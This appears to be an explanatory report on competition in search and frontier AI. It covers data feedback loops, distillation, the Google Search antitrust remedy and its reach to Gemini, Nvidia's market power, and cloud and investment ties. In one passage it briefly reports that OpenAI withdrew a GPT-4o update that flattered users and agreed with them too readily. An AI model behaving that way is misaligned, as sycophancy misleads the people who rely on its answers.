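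The extension secretly reversed the order of the results for some of the people trying Bing. They noticed the results were worse and rated Bing lower, but only slightly more of them went back to Google. The best estimate was that Bing's share fell by 3.4 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. However, the experiment could not rule out a fall of about nine points.

Allcott and colleagues calculated that giving Bing all of Google's click and query data would leave Google's share at 88.9%. The feedback loop made other changes in market share only about 1% larger. By contrast, making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people to choose would cut Google's share by 15 points. The CMA, however, had said in 2020 that helping people choose another search engine would achieve little until the other search engines had enough data to improve.

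The data estimate is the weakest part of the experiment. It comes only from new queries, and the researchers call it more speculative than their other results. The experiment also covered only desktop computers, and its participants were better educated than the US population. Bing is already large, so it may have less to gain from more data than a company like Cliqz. Klein and colleagues therefore describe data sharing as necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient. Both studies fit a market in which a very small rival lacks data and a medium-sized one lacks users willing to try it. Judge Mehta has since ordered Google to share some search data and restricted its default deals.

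Studies of other companies also found that the gains from more data level off. Klein and colleagues cite a study of Yahoo, which learned faster when it could recognise the person searching. They also cite an experiment in China on a small search engine that relied on the market leader for search suggestions. When the small engine lost that source, clicks on its suggestions fell by 4.6%. Losing access to a leader's data can therefore hurt a rival without deciding which company leads the market.

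### Frontier AI: data that rivals can get

AI models learn from several kinds of data, some of which are far easier for competitors to get than others. The largest is public text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated how a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls as the training data grows. Loss was proportional to the amount of data raised to a power close to −0.1, so ten times the text cut the loss by about 20%. Extra text can still be useful, because a small fall in loss can visibly improve what a model can do.

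Public text gives no company a lasting lead if every company can collect it. Collecting it has become harder for newcomers as more websites block AI crawlers or demand payment, and a company that copied the web early keeps its copy. Publishers have also complained that they can't easily refuse Google because they need its search traffic. But an old copy is less useful for recent events, and a newcomer can start with free public collections such as Common Crawl.

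Licensed content is available to anyone who can pay, unless the licence is exclusive. In 2024 the discussion site Reddit sold access to its posts to both Google and OpenAI. Sellers usually gain from adding a second buyer, since the content doesn't run out. Licences therefore favour rich companies over poor ones more than they favour the leader over its rich rivals. An exclusive licence for something with no close substitute, such as a large archive of medical records, would be more worrying.

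Developers can also make their own data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by attempting maths and coding problems. A program checked the answers, and training rewarded the correct ones. DeepSeek started from a model already trained on a great deal of human text, but it did not need human examples of how to reason. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, and it needs a lot of computing power. A company without users can therefore replace some of the data it lacks if it has enough chips.

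Distillation, or training on the output of a rival's model, is the fastest way to catch up, and it can take little data. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning that a Google model had written, and it beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition maths. The open-weight model was already strong, so the examples mostly taught it to use what it knew.

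In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and distill its models, which means training their own models on its answers. Distillation has no equivalent in search. Copying Google's results for popular queries does little to help a rival answer rare ones, while a model trained on good answers can often handle questions it has not seen.

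Leaders can make distillation harder, and they forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, hide the models' full reasoning and close suspicious accounts. Distillation also requires a better model to copy, so it narrows a lead more easily than it overturns one. But it weakens the claim that a leader's data is out of rivals' reach, because the model's answers reveal part of what it learned from that data.

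### Frontier AI: data from users

A feedback loop is most likely to come from a leader's conversations with its own users, because rivals can't crawl or license them. These conversations can show that an answer failed, for example when the user rephrases the question, corrects the model or gives up. Hundreds of millions of people use the most popular assistants, so their owners get many more of these signals than a newcomer does.

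In September 2025, the company behind the coding tool Cursor reported a clear gain from such signals. Cursor's Tab feature suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. The company retrained the model on these choices several times a day, drawing on more than 400 million requests a day. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These conditions are close to ideal for a feedback loop, because the signal is immediate, plentiful and easy to interpret. The result doesn't show how fast the gains shrink with scale, since the company did not publish what the model would have learned from a tenth of the data.

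Open conversation gives a poorer signal. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. One change was to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI said may have weakened the training that kept flattery in check. People reward answers that please them, and they often can't tell whether a medical or legal answer is correct. A company with a billion such ratings can still need a few experts to judge which answers are right, and a smaller rival can hire experts too.

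The argument that usage will entrench an AI leader is strongest for data from agents, the AI systems that carry out long tasks such as fixing software or booking travel. Their logs show which steps the agent took, where it got stuck and sometimes whether the job succeeded. Little of this information is on the public web. The company whose agent does the most work will see more rare failures than its rivals, much as Google sees more rare queries, and extra data may stay useful longest for these rare cases.

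The leader can't use all of its logs, however. OpenAI and Anthropic by default do not train on the data of business customers, who pay for much of the agents' work and don't want their code or contracts in a shared model. Companies have more often trained on consumers' data. In August 2025 Anthropic, which had not trained on ordinary consumer chats by default, began asking users for permission and said it would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years. Asking risked annoying users, which suggests that Anthropic thought the data was valuable. Developers also build practice environments, such as copies of websites and software projects with known bugs, where an agent can fail many times without involving customers. These environments partly substitute for logs, and companies can buy them from contractors.

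Old logs may also lose value quickly, since a record of where a 2024 model failed is little help in predicting the mistakes of a much better successor. If they do, a newcomer with equal use catches up within a year in the example of the ten-year lead. Some records stay useful longer, such as a user's correction of a factual mistake or an expert's account of how a job should be done.

An assistant that learns about each user could keep its customers from switching even if the data pooled across users turned out to be worth little. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations, and other assistants have similar memories. Someone who has spent a year telling an assistant about their work and family would have to start again elsewhere, unless they can take the history with them. This helps a leader keep existing customers but does not make its model better for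 new ones. A rule that lets people export their history would make switching easier without affecting the pooled data.

The evidence so far supports a feedback loop more strongly in particular products, such as code completion, than in general-purpose models. This conclusion is tentative because the best data on the question is private. A developer could repeat the Cliqz experiment by training the same model on 10%, 50% and all of its users' conversations and agent logs, then testing each version on common and unusual tasks. A regulator with the CMA's powers could ask for the results, and a company that already trains on those logs has probably made some of these comparisons.

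## The Google Search remedy and generative AI

Judge Mehta's remedy in the Google Search case was the first antitrust decree to cover generative AI products. It limits the deals Google can make to distribute its Gemini assistant, and it entitles some AI companies to data and search results from Google. The lawsuit was about Google's older practice of paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers.

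### How Google kept its monopoly

The US government and a group of states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024, after a nine-week trial, Judge Mehta held that Google had illegally maintained two monopolies, in general search engines and in the text ads that appear among their results. Google already had 80% of US queries in 2009, and the case challenged only how it kept its dominance.

Google had contracts with the browser developers Apple and Mozilla, phone makers such as Samsung and Motorola, and the carriers Verizon and AT&T, according to the California Lawyers Association. It shared advertising revenue with Apple and Mozilla for making Google the default search engine in their browsers. To get Google's app store, Android phone makers had to take a bundle of apps that included Google Search and Chrome. Under further contracts, Google paid these phone makers and the carriers to keep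 rival search engines off the phones.

These contracts covered the places where people typed about half of all US queries. Another 20% came through copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, which also default to Google. That left rivals about 30% of queries to compete for on anything like equal terms.

The searches brought in money as well as data, and the money helped Google win the next round of contracts. Suppose the searches on one phone earn Google $10 a year but would earn a rival only $5, because fewer advertisers use the rival. If Google offers the phone's maker 40% of that revenue, or $4, the rival would have to offer 80% of its revenue to match. Google's share of queries had reached 89% by 2020, and it paid its partners more than $26 billion in 2021.

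Judge Mehta also found that Google had the best search engine, had kept improving it and had benefited when Microsoft missed the shift to phones. Those findings weakened the government's case for a break-up.

### What the judge refused to order

The government wanted Google to sell Chrome immediately, and possibly Android after five years if competition had not returned. Judge Mehta refused both in his opinion of 2 September 2025 in *United States v. Google LLC*. The plaintiffs had never claimed that it was illegal for Google to make its own search engine the default in its own browser, and he could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to the illegal contracts to justify a sale. Chrome also relies on Google for account sign-in, security and data storage, so he expected a sale to leave users with a worse browser.

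Judge Brinkema's later refusal to order a sale echoed this ruling, as The Current's *Google avoids ad tech breakup in monopoly case* noted. But the government had a better legal argument for a sale in ad tech, because AdX was half of an illegal tie, while Google had not used Chrome to impose any of the illegal contracts.

The closest decision was over payments. The plaintiffs asked for a ban on nearly all payments for placing Google's search engine. The judge thought their reasons were sound but refused because he expected the ban to hurt the companies that received the money. If Apple kept Google as the default without being paid, Google would save tens of billions of dollars and keep the searches. If Apple switched to another search engine, many users would switch back, and the new partner would pay less because it would not be bidding against Google. Small browser developers might lose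 income they depend on, and phones might become more expensive.

That is a good argument against an immediate ban on payments, but without one the remedy leaves the main source of Google's advantage in place. Judge Mehta admitted that distributors would have a reason to stay with Google because it can pay more, and said he might reconsider if competition did not return. The experiments with Bing users also suggest that he chose the weaker tool, because the predicted effect of getting people to try a rival was much larger than that of sharing Google's data. But a payment ban would get people to try a rival only if Apple and others actually switched, and an Apple executive, Eddy Cue, testified that Google was still the best choice for its customers.

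Judge Mehta also declined to require Google to show users a screen for choosing a search engine. Android phones in the EU have had such screens since 2020, and Google has lost little market share there.

### Rules that reach Gemini

Google may still pay for default placement, but the remedy bars several ways of making those payments exclusive. Google may not require phone makers to install Search, Chrome or Gemini as a condition of licensing the Play Store or any other app. It also may not make payment for one product depend on the placement of another, or stop a partner from carrying a rival search engine, browser or AI product.

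When the two sides drafted the judgment, Google sought looser rules for AI. Its version would have let it deny Google Maps to a phone maker that did not also take Gemini. Google argued that it had no market power in AI assistants and that Microsoft used similar conditions for its Copilot assistant. In its opinion of 5 December 2025, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found no evidence that Microsoft did so. Judge Mehta added that the remedy was meant to let others compete, regardless of what Google's rivals were free to do. He cited the Microsoft litigation of the early 2000s, in which the courts had extended a decree to new technologies that could do the same job as the software at issue.

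He did accept Google's narrower definition of an AI product. The rules cover products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics from public information. That includes the Gemini app but not, for example, AI features for sorting pictures in Google Photos.

Default contracts must end after one year. Google had proposed longer contracts that partners could leave each year without a fee. The plaintiffs feared that Google would make leaving expensive in other ways, such as by raising payments each year a partner stayed. With a fixed end date, competitors also know when to bid.

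Apple must be free to choose a provider separately for each device and each place where people search. It could keep Google in Safari and put another company's assistant in Siri, and Google could not cut the Safari payments in response. But Google can still win each placement with a separate one-year contract, so the rule helps rivals only if they can afford to bid.

Google can also promote Gemini inside its own products. The plaintiffs wanted to stop it from favouring Gemini in Chrome. Judge Mehta refused, partly because AI companies commonly promote their assistants in their own products. Meta, for example, puts its assistant in WhatsApp and Instagram, and xAI puts Grok in X.

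### Which AI companies qualify, and for what

To receive data or search results, a company must become a "Qualified Competitor". It must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to US national security and show a plan to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for general search or search text ads. The words "or with" matter to AI companies because a chatbot can draw questions away from search engines without being one. Judge Mehta said that OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo should have no trouble qualifying. A lab that only sells models to businesses would probably find it harder to show a plan to compete in or with these markets, and the national security requirement could exclude Chinese developers.

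The government and the states decide which companies qualify, after consulting a technical committee of independent experts. Google feared that some companies would take the data and drop their plans to compete, so it sought and won a requirement that they requalify every year.

| What Google must provide | What it can keep back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Data about web pages in its index: addresses, duplicates, dates first seen and last crawled, spam scores, device type | The pages' contents and its ranking signals | One snapshot |
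| Records of users' searches and clicks that feed two ranking systems, Glue and RankEmbed | The ranking systems, scores from human raters and Gemini's training data | At least two deliveries |
| Search results for queries from the competitor's users | Results from FastSearch, its quick search for AI models | Five years, with a cap |
| Search text ads | Its data on the ads and advertisers | Five years |

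The index data helps a newcomer decide which pages to collect, but the newcomer still has to crawl them itself. That could be difficult for an AI company, since the plaintiffs said some publishers allow Google's crawler and block its rivals'. The user records are probably more valuable, because they show what people searched for, what Google showed them and what they clicked. A company can use the records to answer queries and improve its algorithms, but only for a competing search engine, search ads or an AI product. It may not sell or share them without permission, and Google must apply privacy-protecting techniques before providing them.

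Access to Google's search results is meant to support a new competitor while it builds its own index. Witnesses said that a newcomer can learn to answer 80% of queries fairly quickly, but that the rest, which are rare or obscure, are much harder. The judge therefore capped the share of queries a competitor can send to Google at 40% in the first year, with the cap falling later.

Google must offer results on terms at least as good as those its other customers get. The plaintiffs had wanted Google to charge only its marginal cost, but the small company Brave objected that it could not cover its costs if it sold its own search results at that price. Apart from Google and Microsoft, Brave was the only US company whose web index could produce all of its search results. Cheap results from Google might have helped AI companies in the short run but left them with fewer suppliers later.

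AI companies may rearrange Google's results for their own products, but they may not train models on them. The freedom to rearrange results matters to OpenAI, which does not want to copy a page of ten blue links. AI companies also have no right to FastSearch, which Google sells through its cloud business for grounding answers in current web pages. Judge Mehta thought FastSearch would do little for rival search engines, and the plaintiffs had not asked him to bar Google from refusing to sell the cloud service to a competitor. The decree therefore does more to help AI companies build search products than to guarantee them access to the tool designed for chatbots.

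### Why AI made the judge more cautious

No witness at the 2023 trial described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing presented it as the main one. *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (Lima-Strong, 2025) notes that there was little sign of this when the government sued.

The change weakened the argument for a payment ban. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had testified that investors saw search as Silicon Valley's "biggest no fly zone". By 2025 AI companies were raising and spending hundreds of billions of dollars on products that could answer many of the same questions as search. In the example of the phone, a rival that earns $5 a year can offer the maker more than $4 if its investors will bear the loss. Judge Mehta therefore hoped that Google would not outbid a company with a better product.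 He was also wary of handicapping Google in a market with strong competitors.

Judge Mehta had some evidence that AI was taking searches away from Google. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. Google also trailed in assistants. In March 2025 it estimated that the Gemini app received 140 million queries a day, compared with 1.2 billion for ChatGPT, and that Gemini had about 8% of queries across the six assistants Google counted.

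His other findings weaken the conclusion. People seldom used chatbots for commercial queries, such as shopping searches, which advertisers pay the most for. Google's US queries had also risen by 1.5–2% after it introduced AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its results page. Rivals had money but had not yet threatened much of the income Google uses to pay for default placement.

Although AI made Judge Mehta more cautious about some remedies, it was also the reason he extended the contract rules to Gemini, and it helped him justify data sharing. Google's economist, Kevin Murphy, warned that Google would invest less in search if it had to share the results. The plaintiffs' economist, Tasneem Chipty, expected better rivals to force Google to keep innovating. Mehta sided mostly with her, partly because competition in AI made it too risky for Google to cut back.

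### Has Google carried its power into AI?

MLex described the ruling as relying on AI to displace search, and warned that the world might have changed by the time a court imposed a stronger remedy. PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy* reported that a bipartisan brief in the appeals court attacked the same reasoning in 2026. Critics of the ruling can point out that Google may use its search profits to buy placement for Gemini, and its search page and browser to promote it. Meta and xAI also promote their own assistants, but neither has Google's roughly 90% share of US search.

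Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported more than 450 million monthly users for the Gemini app in July 2025 and more than 750 million in February 2026. A PPC Land headline put Google's share of AI models at 21%, compared with 8% for Gemini in early 2025, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. OpenAI was still well ahead in October 2025, when it reported 800 million *weekly* users for ChatGPT.

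Gemini's growth alone does not show that Google is extending its search monopoly, since Google also released much better models in that period. It would be more useful to compare Android phones that come with Gemini installed with iPhones, where people have to download it. If Gemini did much better against other assistants on Android than on iPhones, after allowing for differences between the two groups of users, distribution would be the likelier explanation.

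The evidence on search itself supports the critics. Alphabet reported that search revenue grew 17% in the last quarter of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots were already displacing Google's main business. Google could still be losing some kinds of questions to chatbots while earning more from the rest.

Apple's decisions support both sides, since Google has won an important AI customer that is also giving its users more choice. Apple was preparing to use Gemini models in parts of its new Siri and to open iOS 27, its next iPhone software, to other companies' assistants, according to iClarified (2026). The decree bars Google from making its payments for Safari depend on a default position for Gemini in Siri. It is less clear whether a Google model running unseen inside Siri counts as a default AI product.

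### The appeals

Google appealed on 16 January 2026 and asked the court to pause some of the remedies. Mulholland (2026), in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, argued that people use Google because they want to, and that Apple and Mozilla had testified that they chose it for its quality. The Justice Department and the states filed their own appeal on 3 February (Bloomberg Law, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026).

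Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling. If that fails, it wants to exclude AI companies such as OpenAI from the data it was ordered to share, arguing that their products "did not even exist" in the period the case covered and are already successful, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). This objection is stronger against data sharing, which helps companies that the old contracts never shut out, than against the limits on Gemini contracts, which stop Google from repeating its conduct. Judge Mehta also refused to make Google share Gemini's training data because AI was already competitive without it. But a remedy is supposed to reopen the search market, and AI companies may be the most likely to enter it.

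The government's appeal focuses on the payment ban, arguing that Judge Mehta made a legal error by rejecting it without deciding whether competition needed it, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026). His December opinion gives this argument some support. When Google complained that one-year contracts would burden its partners, he quoted a Supreme Court ruling that courts must order effective relief "whatever the adverse effect of such a decree on private interests". Three months earlier, harm to those partners had been his main reason for allowing the payments. The two decisions are compatible if a ban would have harmed partners much more than one-year contracts, or done less for competition, but he did not determine how important a ban was to competition.

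Outside groups have sided with the government. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which campaigns for stronger enforcement, asked the court to ban payments for defaults. Eight economists, lawyers and technologists also urged a stronger remedy, according to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief*. The states say that without a ban Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google replied in October that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

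Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides had asked the D.C. Circuit to prioritize the appeal and hear it as early as 9 December 2026. As of 21 October, the court had not scheduled a hearing, according to the cover of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), so a decision is unlikely before 2027.

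### The technical committee

The judgment took effect in early February 2026 and lasts six years. Judge Mehta had allowed about a year to set up the technical committee and its processes. In January he appointed its first three members: Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd, a former chief scientist of the US Census Bureau. They later chose two more, the Yale economist Dirk Bergemann and the technology executive CJ Saretto, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*.

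Abowd's experience may be especially useful, since the Census Bureau also has to publish detailed data without exposing individuals. Search records are harder to anonymise than most data because people search for names, addresses and illnesses. Removing rare queries would protect people's privacy, but it would also remove the queries that small competitors most need.

Much of the early work went into disputes about the committee. PYMNTS reported in February that Google pays for it and that the government wanted full-time members with salaries like those of senior Silicon Valley executives. *Search remedies in Google antitrust case can work*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that Google suggested part-time roles and that its request to pause remedies did not cover the committee's work.

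In May the two sides disagreed over how much of what other companies tell the committee Google could see, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026). A search start-up might have to reveal its product plans to the committee to qualify, and would not want Google to read them. But Google has a right to object to the committee's recommendations, and it is hard to object without knowing the reasons for them. Judge Mehta decided in June that Google should get more information about the committee, but voiced concern about a "battle royale", according to May's *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* (2026). In mid-August the parties were still negotiating whether anyone could force the committee's staff to testify, according to another *Joint Status Report* (2026).

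These delays matter because the most useful remedies depend on the committee. It advises on who qualifies, how often Google must deliver user records, how quickly the cap on search results falls and the terms of the licences. Each licence for search results lasts five years even if it starts late in the decree, so a slow start does not shorten it but does give Google longer to establish Gemini before rivals can use the data.

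## Chips, cloud and investments in AI labs

Data is useful to an AI developer only if the developer has the chips and data centres to train on it. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply much of this computing power and also invest in AI labs. Competition authorities have examined these relationships, but none in Europe or the United States has yet ruled that one broke competition law.

### How dominant is Nvidia?

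In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making and delivering its products, was 74.8%. After research and other running costs, its operating profit was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue.

Judge Brinkema treated AdX's 20% fee as evidence of monopoly power because rivals charged half as much and AdX kept its customers. Nvidia's margin is harder to interpret because its prices have to cover years of design work and demand for AI chips has exceeded supply for most of the time since 2023. Even a seller with several strong rivals could have charged a lot under those conditions. Scarcity can't explain an ad exchange's fee, because running another million auctions costs almost nothing. Stronger evidence of Nvidia's monopoly power would be that it kept its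 prices up after comparable chips became cheaper and easy to get.

Nvidia's market share depends on which chips are counted. Analysts usually put it at 80% or more of AI chip sales, but sales figures leave out most of the chips that Google and Amazon design, which are mainly for their own data centres. The research group Epoch AI included those chips and estimated around the start of 2026 that Nvidia supplied about 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. That difference could decide the outcome under the 60% and 70% thresholds from the ad tech case.

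A lab that rents computing power can use Google's chips, called TPUs, as a substitute for Nvidia's. A small cloud company that needs chips for its own data center has had fewer options, because Google long kept TPUs in-house. That is changing. In December 2025 Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, disclosed that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of TPU systems.

### Software, networks and queues

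Programmers use Nvidia's chips through its software platform, CUDA, which Fortune (2026) called the industry's de facto standard. Code tuned for CUDA doesn't run on chips from Nvidia's rival AMD until someone adapts it, and the adapted version may be slower at first. Gannett faced a similar delay in ad tech, where it needed a year to change ad servers.

Nvidia's biggest customers have the resources to switch to other chips. Anthropic already runs its models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's. *Hyperscalers*, the largest cloud companies, have the engineers to switch, and several design chips themselves. They bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, more than half of the total, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds,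 industrial companies and other businesses. Sales to this group nearly tripled in a year, while sales to hyperscalers rose by about 70%. Nvidia's lock-in probably matters most for these smaller buyers, much as Google's power over publishers came from small advertisers who used only AdWords.

A tying claim would most likely involve networking. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so thousands of chips each do part of the calculation and constantly exchange results. If the network is slow, expensive chips sit idle. Nvidia acquired much of its networking technology by buying the Israeli company Mellanox for $7 billion in 2020, and it now sells whole racks of 72 processors joined by its own links.

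Under the test Judge Brinkema applied to AdX and DFP, the government would have to show that chips and networking are separate products and that Nvidia made customers take one to get the other. Broadcom and Arista sell competing network equipment, which supports the first point. There is little evidence for the second. A customer may buy Nvidia's network because it works better with Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia can argue that a rack is a single machine. In the 2001 Microsoft case, the D.C. Circuit refused to treat ties between a software platform and its add-ons as automatically illegal, because combining them can improve the product. A court might take the same view of a rack of chips. Google's version of this defence was weak because nothing technical stopped AdX from sending live bids to other ad servers.

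Nvidia also decides who gets scarce chips first. In February 2024 Jonathan Ross, who ran the rival chip designer Groq, told the *Wall Street Journal* that customers feared slower deliveries if Nvidia learned they were talking to competitors. Nvidia has said it allocates chips fairly. Ross, who now works at Nvidia, was then a competitor describing the fears of customers he didn't name, so his account is weak evidence. But a deliberate delay would be hard to detect in a shortage, just as publishers would struggle to notice AdX responding to Prebid a little late. The Google case relied on internal documents, and the public has seen nothing comparable from Nvidia.

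### Lending customers the money

Nvidia helps finance its customers. It put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds, mainly AI model makers and start-ups, in its 2026 financial year, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of the company's annual filing.

Nvidia also guarantees other companies' leases. In August 2026 it published the form of a guarantee for data-centre leases around Piketon, Ohio, with the tenant's name blacked out (Nvidia, 2026). If the guarantee takes effect, Nvidia either covers the landlord's losses or takes over the lease. Its total liability is capped at $105 billion for sites with 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, or almost $25 billion per gigawatt.

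The landlord would not sign without Nvidia's guarantee, so the guarantee makes possible a data centre that might otherwise not exist. It could also limit competition if the tenant had to fill the site with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gave the guarantee in return for promises in a separate, confidential letter, which an investigator would want to read. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) warned that Nvidia's financing of smaller clouds that buy its chips exposed the company to an antitrust suit.

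Google also used money to secure customers when it paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default. But those payments covered search on products people already owned, and barely expanded the market. Nvidia's financing adds computing capacity, which gives it a better efficiency defence. Nvidia's rivals use similar methods. Fortune reported that AMD gave Meta an option on up to 10% of AMD's shares as part of a chip deal, after a similar arrangement with OpenAI. In effect, AMD is offering buyers a discount in shares to win them away from Nvidia.

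### The investigations of Nvidia

China has gone furthest, though its case is the least informative about tying. It approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in April 2020 on seven conditions, two of which it kept secret. The five public ones covered bundling, supply, interoperability, open-source software and information protection, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal* (2026). Nvidia also had to keep supplying Chinese customers.

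In September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the terms. Nvidia had sold weaker chips in China to comply with US export controls, so complying with US rules put it in breach of China's. In November 2025 the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of US chip companies, but Nvidia still warned of possible penalties in its annual filing three months later. On 2 December 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, said Nvidia had also promised Beijing not to move some critical technology to the United States (*Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval*, 2026). He didn't identify the technology or say whether the promise still holds. Nvidia's latest forecast assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China.

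France may produce the first European ruling. Investigators raided Nvidia's French offices in September 2023 during an inquiry into cloud computing, and later opened a separate case on the company. In 2024 the French competition authority warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA. Its chief investigator, Umberto Berkani, said in July 2026 that "we are nearing the end of the investigation" but gave no date for a decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). On 4 December the authority co-hosted a summit of G7 competition agencies on the inputs AI depends on (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026, *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7*).

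The European Commission has examined Nvidia mainly by reviewing the company's purchase of Run:ai, whose software allocates work among chips. It approved the purchase in December 2024. It thought that Nvidia probably dominated the world market for data-centre graphics processors, but that customers had alternatives to Run:ai. The same month, the Commission also asked companies whether Nvidia bundled its products, but it has not published any findings on bundling.

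The US Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden. It covers the company's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and the way it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The investigation was still open in mid-November 2026, according to a Semafor report summarised by Seyfferth (2026). The department has not filed a case.

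### Cloud: the UK findings

The CMA's inquiry into cloud computing, which ended in July 2025, provides firmer evidence than any of the Nvidia cases because it drew on the companies' own prices and contracts. The CMA found that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each had 30–40% of UK spending on basic cloud infrastructure, while Google had 5–10%. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year, and AWS and Microsoft both earned returns well above their cost of capital. UK customers spent more than £10 billion on cloud services in 2024, so a 5% overcharge would cost them about £500 million a year.

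One barrier to switching is the egress fee, which a customer pays to move data out of a cloud. At Amazon's US list prices, which fall from 9 to 5 cents per gigabyte as volume grows, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) costs about $54,000. Since 2024 the big providers have waived the fee for customers who leave altogether, but a company that keeps its data in one cloud and runs software in another still pays it. The fee hardly matters to a frontier lab, which may spend billions on computing, but a hospital or retailer that moves data every day may choose the AI models its existing cloud offers to avoid the cost.

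Technical differences are another barrier to switching clouds. Each cloud has its own databases, security settings and tools, and engineers trained on one need time to learn another. The CMA did not find that discounts for committing to spend a certain amount were harming competition.

The CMA's finding on Microsoft's licences is the closest to ad tech. Many companies run older systems on Windows Server and the database SQL Server. Microsoft charges more to run this software on AWS or Google's cloud than on its own cloud, Azure, and the CMA concluded that this made it harder for AWS and Google to compete. Like Google with AdX, Microsoft owns something customers already need and makes it less attractive to use with a rival's product.

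Microsoft replied that AWS and Google were growing fast and that a company shouldn't have to subsidise its competitors. Both were growing, but they might have grown faster with equal prices. Microsoft has a stronger defence in its 30–40% market share, which is far below DFP's 91% and would probably defeat a US monopolisation claim over cloud infrastructure. A claim over Windows Server itself might be more likely to succeed.

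Instead of imposing remedies, the CMA's inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft strategic market status, a UK designation that lets it write conduct rules for a company. At the end of March 2026 the CMA chose a narrower course. AWS and Microsoft agreed to make changes on egress fees and connections between clouds, and the CMA said it would open an investigation in May into Microsoft's business software, which would let it address the licensing complaint.

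The European Commission had already opened two investigations in November 2025 into whether AWS and Azure should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. Neither meets the law's usual thresholds for user numbers, which suit consumer services better than cloud computing. The Commission aimed to finish both in about a year, and opened a third inquiry into whether the law suits cloud markets. Google then withdrew a complaint about Microsoft's licences, saying the new investigations would cover the issue. A separate EU law, the Data Act, bans charges for switching cloud providers from 12 January 2027.

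### Revenue shares, commitments and exclusivity

Cloud companies' investments in labs come with conditions. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, using its power to demand documents, and published a staff report in January 2025. The investors had rights to a share of the labs' revenue or profits, to some consultation, and in some cases to exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. FTC staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing and talent, raise the cost of switching clouds, and give cloud companies sensitive information about the labs. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman three days after the report came out, dissented from the part on possible harms.

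A revenue share works like a royalty. OpenAI has reportedly paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, so about $4 of a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription would go to Microsoft. AdX charged the same percentage, but for running an auction, while Microsoft supplied billions of dollars when OpenAI's success was far from certain. A revenue share could still weaken competition, because OpenAI would have to pay Microsoft part of every sale it won from Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

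A spending commitment is a lab's promise to buy a set amount of computing over several years. In a securities filing on 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic is betting that revenue will keep growing quickly. A supplier can borrow against such commitments to build data centres, and a lab without them may have to buy computing at short notice. Anthropic blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for most of its third-quarter operating loss.

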